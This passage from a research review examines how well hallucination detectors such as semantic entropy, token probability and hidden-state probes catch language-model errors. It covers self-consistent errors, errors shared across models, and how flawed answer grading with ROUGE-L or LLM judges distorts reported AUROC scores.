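| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The drop for semantic entropy is the largest but the least informative, because it follows from the definition of a self-consistent error. An error is self-consistent only if every sample has the same meaning, so its entropy has to be near 0. If all these errors scored exactly 0, and so did 92% of the correct answers, the AUROC would be 0.46. The other 8% of correct answers would be rated more likely to be wrong than any of the errors.

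The definition also partly explains the drop for token probability, since a model usually gives high probability to an answer that it repeats. P(True), in which the model judges whether its own answer is true, and the probe also did worse on self-consistent errors. These results are more informative because neither method compares samples. Across the four models, the probe's score fell by 0.06 to 0.14. It still reached 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors, so a model's hidden states contain some evidence of them. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other reached only 0.69 to 0.79.

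Darshan and colleagues found a similar difference and acknowledged the same circularity. Their agreement-based detector had an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 lower on repeated errors than on varied ones, largely because they had used agreement to separate the two groups. When they instead compared the wording or meaning of whole responses, the gap was 0.08 to 0.29.

A stricter test used only one response at a time. This was possible because Dream and LLaDA are diffusion models, which fill in a masked text over many steps, so a detector can track when each word of the answer becomes fixed. The gap was then 0.04 to 0.16, and it was statistically clear in four of six comparisons. Repeated errors were harder to detect than varied ones but still detectable, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79.

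Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for a different internal sign of hallucination. They suggest that a model learns a true fact from many contexts, so small changes to its weights do little to disturb it, while a memorised error depends on precise weight values. Their method adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question. It then measures how much the noise changes the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the weights to make the model's answer more likely. A large change suggests a hallucination.

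Liew and colleagues report that this method does better than entropy. They also measured the sensitivity to the weights directly and found it was 2.5 times as high for repeated errors as for facts. But their score also multiplies the change in direction by the size of the original gradient, which tends to be larger when the model gives its answer a lower probability. Some of the method's success may therefore come from detecting ordinary uncertainty.

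### Why would a model settle on a wrong answer?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an influential explanation of why models guess, but much of it applies better to varied errors than to repeated ones. In their opening example, they ask DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knows, and get three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their analysis predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. But each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, and the analysis gives no reason for a model to prefer one of them.

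"Why Language Models Hallucinate" discusses two other causes that could produce repeated errors. One is false information in the training text, such as a common misconception, which a model may learn just as it learns a fact. The other is a model that is badly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of separate letters. This affects every sample, so the error recurs even though the wrong answer varies. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

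Later training may turn varied guesses into one repeated guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Such marking also favours repeating the most likely guess. Suppose 1913 has a 0.4 chance of being right, and 1931 and 1926 each have a 0.3 chance. Always answering 1913 earns 0.4 points on average, while choosing among the three years in proportion to those chances earns 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34.

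There is some evidence that this happens. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives an example in which two versions of Llama 3 8B made the same medical error, but only the version trained to follow instructions made it consistently. Neither result shows that test marking was the cause. Tan and colleagues also don't settle what causes self-consistent errors, but they name misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes.

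Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the prompt. If a wrong answer lost nine points, answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% likely to be right. A model that was 40% sure would score better on average by declining. But a model that was 95% sure of a misconception would still answer, so penalties should reduce guesses more than errors from false beliefs.

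### Errors that follow an earlier error

In long answers, such as the biographies checked with semantic entropy, an early false statement could make later samples agree. Chakrabarti (2026) studied long answers from Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters in *Reliability Scales Inversely*. A Claude model with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported.

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower, on average, for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in an answer. For the largest of the four models, it fell from 0.26 to 0.17. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims (10,900) as first ones (2,858). In the largest model's answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims after an unsupported one were unsupported, compared with 29% of those after a supported one.

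This supports the idea that an early error makes later ones look more certain, but it doesn't establish that detection gets worse. Showing that would require comparing the later false claims with true claims at similar points in the answers. If entropy falls just as much for true claims, a detector could still rank false claims above true ones. Chakrabarti leaves a direct comparison of detectors to later work. The entropy result comes from small models of one family with their reasoning switched off, and it relies on labels that no person checked.

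### Does a second model make the same mistakes?

A second model, as used in SAC3 and cross-examination, helps only if it does not repeat the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were self-consistent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) seem to show the opposite in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

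The two findings are compatible because the percentages have different denominators. Tan and colleagues count every question on which Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those that Llama answered correctly. Kim, Garg and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose one model repeats a wrong answer to each of 100 questions, and a second model gets 70 of them right. If the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first to 60% of the other 30, the two share 18 wrong answers. If the second model repeats its answer in every sample for half of those 18, the overlap is 9 of the original 100 questions, or 9%.

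A user who wants to know whether a second model will expose an error needs the first kind of figure, because the second model exposes the error by answering correctly. But 9.6% comes from one favourable pair, in which the checking model was five times as large as the other. On the leaderboards, more accurate models were more likely to share their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Wrong reference answers may explain some of this. When a question's reference answer is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models.

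Ding also found that models from different companies share errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. Adding more models does not always help either. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it compared got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and that they all chose the same wrong answer on some of them.

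Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of shared errors. Suppose two models judge the same false claims and wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both models. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

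One study tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, using probes to read each model's verdict from its hidden states. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The two probes in a pair disagreed on only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

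Logical checks can find some shared errors without reference answers. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both have made a mistake. But if both reject the first claim and accept the second, their answers are consistent, so the check can't detect the error. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the errors shared by two models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset.

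### Reading the second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues give the second model the question and the first model's answer, and a probe uses the resulting hidden state to estimate whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this estimate and one from a probe on the first model. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding Qwen2.5 14B as the second model raised the AUROC on SciQ's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The second model processes only one answer and generates none, so this is much faster than sampling many answers from both models. The method requires labelled training examples and access to the internals of both models.

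The next table shows results with different second models for answers by Qwen2.5 7B, again on SciQ's self-consistent errors. The probe on Qwen2.5 7B alone scored 0.825.

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes combined | Weight on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

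The small models each added a little, and the one from a different family added slightly more. The large models helped most, but almost entirely through their own probes. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weighting gave the first model no weight. A large second model therefore seems to help mostly because it is a better judge, and much less because it makes different mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they trained a classifier to find false claims that two models had both accepted. The classifier did no better with the hidden states of both models than with those of the better model alone. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones, so a company using such a classifier would probably need labelled errors from its own field.

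## Do the reported detection scores measure factual error?

Most detection scores measure how well a detector agrees with automatic labels, which are often wrong. When researchers replaced labels based on word overlap with labels from a language-model judge, several detectors scored much worse, though semantic entropy declined less than most. In this section, hallucination means a false statement, except in tasks where the model has to stay within a document.

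### How a test marks the answers

A test of a detector starts with a set of questions, each with a short reference answer. A language model answers the questions, and a marker compares each answer with its reference. The detector scores the same answers without seeing the references. The detector's AUROC therefore depends on both its scores and the marks.

Studies differ in how they decide whether an answer is correct. According to Valjakka and colleagues, the EigenScore paper counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.5, and also reported results with a similarity measure. Other papers set the ROUGE-L threshold at 0.3. The *Nature* study of semantic entropy used GPT-4 to judge whether each short answer meant the same as the reference.

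ROUGE-L is badly suited to this job because the references are short. If the reference is one word, an answer of n words can score at most 2/(n + 1). At six words that is 0.29, so a threshold of 0.3 marks every answer of six or more words as wrong, even if it is correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It replied in twelve words that Jane Austen wrote the book and that it came out in 1813. The reference is "1813", so the answer scores 2/13, or 0.15, and fails. Another model gave "23 episodes" as the length of a television season that had 24. That answer shares one of its two words with the reference, so it scores 0.5 and passes.

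The effect on a detector's score depends on the kind of marking error. Let a be the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, and b the share of answers marked right that are really wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 0.1, a detector whose true AUROC is 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.74. But if the marker wrongly fails long answers and the detector also tends to flag them, the marker's errors can raise the measured AUROC instead.

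### Rescoring the detectors

Janiak and colleagues tested detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They marked every answer twice, once by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. To find out which marker to trust, they had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

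| Marker | Marked wrong | Of these, wrong according to people | Wrong answers missed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 3 | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91 | 67 | 3 | 86.5% |

ROUGE-L missed hardly any wrong answers because it failed most of the right ones too. (One passage in the paper describes the opposite pattern, but the abstract agrees with the table.)

The sample deliberately favoured answers on which the two markers disagreed, so both markers' error rates are probably higher here than on ordinary answers. An appendix implies that they disagreed on all 200, which can't be right, since both caught 67 of the same 70 wrong answers. The counts do show that they disagreed on at least 76. The judge is clearly the better marker, but it still rejected 24 answers that people accepted.

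The next table shows each detector's AUROC under the two sets of marks, averaged over the three question sets. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a response's hidden states occupy.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
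| Token probability | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

In their abstract, Janiak and colleagues report drops of up to 45.9%. That figure comes from token probability on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They divide the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives a fall of 31%. Neither percentage describes the loss well, because guessing scores 0.5. The detector kept less than a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

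Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of any detector under the judge's marks for both models, although its AUROC on Mistral's NQ-Open answers still fell from 0.836 to 0.729. Some of the published results for EigenScore depended on ROUGE, but the *Nature* result did not.

Flawed grading of answers can mislead the people who develop detectors. Janiak and colleagues adapted effective rank to detect hallucinations, and it appeared to work as well as semantic entropy when answers were graded with ROUGE-L, but they now present it as a negative result.

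### How much can answer length explain?

The last row of the table is a simple baseline that counts the tokens in the answer and treats longer answers as more suspicious. Under ROUGE-L, it beat every real detector on average for both models. This is expected because ROUGE-L automatically marks long answers as wrong. In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. On NQ-Open, four repetitions raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.85 to 0.96.

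Answer length still helped predict the judge's marks, especially when the prompt included five example answers. In that setting, the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Mistral, average length beat EigenScore, which scored 0.694. The variation in length between samples was a better predictor than average length for Llama (0.751) but a much worse one for Mistral (0.610), so a developer would need labelled answers to know which measure to use.

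Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds context to make a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. Refusals may also contribute to the difference in length. The judge's labels count refusals as hallucinations, and Llama refused 19% of the NQ-Open questions and 22% of the SQuAD questions when the prompt included example answers. If refusals are usually longer than a two-word answer, counting tokens will flag them as hallucinations, even though a refusal is not a false statement.

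Some detectors may score well partly because they measure answer length. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. These correlations don't prove that the detectors measure only length, because wrong answers could be both longer and more varied. Comparing right and wrong answers of the same length would distinguish the two explanations.

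### When a true detail counts as a hallucination

A language-model judge can also apply the wrong standard. It may treat the reference as a source and fail anything the reference doesn't support. A reference such as "1931" supports almost nothing, so this rule fails correct answers that add a true detail. Here are four answers to "When did the Velden Museum open?", assuming that the museum opened in 1931 and that its founder was a botanist:

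| Answer | Faithful to the reference "1931"? | Factually correct? |
|---|---|---|
| In 1931. | yes | yes |
| In 1931. Its founder was a botanist. | no | yes |
| In 1931. Its founder was a banker. | no | no |
| In 1913. | no | no |

The two standards disagree only about the second answer, because its added detail is true but missing from the reference.

Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect using 900 answers, three models' replies to each of 300 questions. One annotator labelled them for factual correctness, using the web when the reference didn't settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271. Seven language models then judged the 900 answers with two prompts. The first prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support. The second limited it to claims that are contradicted or false, and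 explained that a correct detail missing from the reference is acceptable.

The comparison uses kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. For the 300 answers from Llama 3 8B, the annotator marked 134 as hallucinated. With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 243, including 110 that the annotator had passed, and missed one hallucination. They agreed on 189 answers, or 63%. Two markers who flagged 243 and 134 answers at random would agree, on average, on 0.81 × 0.447 + 0.19 × 0.553, or 46.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.630 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467), or 0.31. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 20 answers that the annotator had passed and missed 13 hallucinations. Agreement rose to 89% and kappa to 0.78, close to the kappa of 0.81 between the two people on their shared sample.

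The table shows kappa for five of the judges.

| Judge | Llama answers, first prompt | Llama answers, second prompt | Mistral answers, first prompt | Mistral answers, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

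With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers because it followed the instructions to reject unsupported claims and not to use outside knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the annotator under both prompts, apparently because it followed the first one less literally. A researcher who used the first prompt to label test data would get very different labels from these two leading models. A clear definition also doesn't make up for a weak judge, since Llama 3 8B got worse with the second prompt and missed many errors.

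The second prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 mini use a short and a long version of each definition. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.41 with the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 with the long one, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 with the short and long correctness prompts. The definition affected kappa far more than the length of the prompt did. When they removed the additional details from answers, the false alarm rate under the faithfulness prompt fell from 53% to 23%.

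Automatic scores did worse than the better judges. ROUGE-L matched the annotator best at thresholds between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5, and even then kappa never exceeded 0.48. An entailment model that checked answers against the reference flagged nearly all of them.

Even good judges disagree with the annotator more often on long answers. With the second prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The labels are therefore least reliable for long answers, which length-based detectors are most likely to flag.

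### OpenHalDet: the same detectors on many tasks

Both studies used fairly short factual questions. OpenHalDet, a test by Li and colleagues, runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets that also include summaries, mathematics, code and software commands. Every detector receives the same answers, from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini labels them. The next table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. The probe, SAPLMA, was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset.

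| Task | SelfCheckGPT, entailment | Token probability | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (eight datasets) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Code | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Software commands | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

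No detector was best everywhere, and access to a model's internals did not guarantee a good score. On Llama 3.2 3B, the detectors that read hidden states had average scores ranging from 0.57 to 0.75. Probes trained on labelled answers did best overall, but GPT-4o mini supplied both their training labels and the test labels, which may have inflated their scores.

Every method did poorly on summaries, where the highest AUROC with any of the four models was 0.70. One possible reason is that two faithful summaries of the same article can select different facts, which a sampling method may treat as disagreement. Some labels may also be wrong. The summaries come from XSum, where most reference summaries contain details that the article doesn't support, and the judge is told to accept an answer that matches the reference. A model could therefore reproduce such a detail from memory and have its summary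 labelled correct. The summary test also has only 200 examples, so each score has a margin of error of about 0.08.

Some of the code results are even less certain. One of the two code datasets has 33 test examples, and the 95% interval for SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant on Llama 3.2 3B runs from 0.31 to 0.76.

Refusals also make studies harder to compare. OpenHalDet excludes them from the AUROC, Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations, and Valjakka and colleagues count them as free of hallucination. If a model often declines to answer questions on which its samples disagree, the same detector could look better or worse depending on how the study treats refusals.

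### Why is semantic entropy so much lower in OpenHalDet?

Averaged over all 17 datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.58 and 0.62 for the four models, compared with 0.79 in the *Nature* study. Part of the difference comes from the harder mix of tasks, but semantic entropy also scored lower in OpenHalDet on TriviaQA, a dataset that Janiak and colleagues used too. With answers from Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.71 in OpenHalDet and 0.83 in their study.

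OpenHalDet draws five samples per question and the earlier study drew ten. More samples give a better estimate, but the smaller number is unlikely to be the main reason for the low score, because SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant scored 0.92 on TriviaQA with the same five samples. That variant was also scored against the same labels, so bad labels can't explain it either. GPT-4o mini marked the answers in both studies, and Llama refused only about 1% of the TriviaQA questions in the earlier one, so the treatment of refusals makes little difference.

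The way OpenHalDet groups and weights the samples is a more likely cause. It groups them with RoBERTa, a small entailment model, while the *Nature* study used GPT-3.5 on one-sentence answers. RoBERTa may well put two solutions into separate groups when they reach the same number by different steps, and it is probably even less reliable at comparing two versions of a program.

The weights could distort the scores more. OpenHalDet weights each sample by the probability of its whole sequence, whereas the *Nature* method first adjusts for length. If the log-probabilities are sums over all the tokens, as the description suggests, small differences per token add up over a long answer. For example, three worked solutions with different final answers might have log-probabilities of −40, −45 and −50. The first would get 99.3% of the weight, and the entropy would be 0.04, compared with 1.10 under equal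 weights. The score would then indicate near-certainty even though all three answers differ. This would fit the AUROC of 0.51 on school mathematics, where the answers include the working. Rescoring the same samples with the count-only version of semantic entropy would test this explanation.

A score near 0.5 may also come from a detector that works backwards. OpenHalDet uses the test labels to determine whether a high score means more or less risk, so it would report an AUROC of 0.45 as 0.55. Cherif (2026) found in *HalluScan* that semantic entropy gave higher risk scores to correct answers than to incorrect ones in a small test of models with 1.5 billion to 3 billion parameters.

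### What the detectors cost

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on Llama 3.2 3B with one graphics card. The times below are for up to 100 questions, averaged over four datasets, and include generating any extra answers a method needs. The AUROC comes from the full test of 17 datasets.

| Detector | Extra outputs per question | Time | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0 | 4.5 seconds | 0.66 |
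| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0 | 4.6 seconds | 0.75 |
| Model states its confidence | 1, very short | 11 seconds | 0.58 |
| Model judges its own answer | 1 | 174 seconds | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 5 | 441 seconds | 0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT, embedding similarity | 5 | 444 seconds | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 444 seconds | 0.62 |

For the sampling methods, generating the five extra answers took nearly all of the time, and comparing them added only a few seconds. SelfCheckGPT took about 100 times as long as token probability and scored two or three AUROC points higher. The extra time may still be worthwhile with a commercial model whose token probabilities aren't available, since the other fast method, asking the model how confident it is, performed worst.

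The time listed for the probe excludes the work of labelling answers to train it, so the probe may not be the most efficient detector, though it looks that way in the table. By contrast, the 453 seconds listed for semantic entropy probes includes generating the samples needed for training, although a trained probe needs no extra answers. SAR is listed at 5.1 seconds despite using the same five samples, so its time seems to exclude generating them.

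### Languages other than English

Datta and colleagues tested four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters in five languages. The models answered far fewer questions correctly in the languages with less training data. Llama 70B, for example, gave the capital of Irion County, Texas, correctly in English and German but named other towns in Hindi and Bengali. The models' accuracy often fell several times as much as the detectors' AUROC, which in some cases was higher than in English. A model that answers fewer questions correctly in Bengali may therefore still show signs of uncertainty about its wrong answers.

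The labels are also less reliable outside English. For the factual questions, Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the exact text of the reference answer. This avoids ROUGE's penalty for long answers, but it marks a correct name as wrong if the spelling differs, which is common when a name is written in another script. In a hand check of 750 answers, the rule was right more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% of the time in the other languages. GPT-4o mini translated the questions and references, and about one translation in ten contained an error.

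Such labeling errors could account for part of any gap between languages. If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong at random in English and 12% in Bengali, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 in both languages would appear to score 0.77 in English and 0.73 in Bengali. The small drops that Datta and colleagues measured may therefore overstate how much worse the detectors really are. But if the spelling rule wrongly rejects the same unusual names that make a model's samples vary, the errors would inflate the detectors' scores instead.
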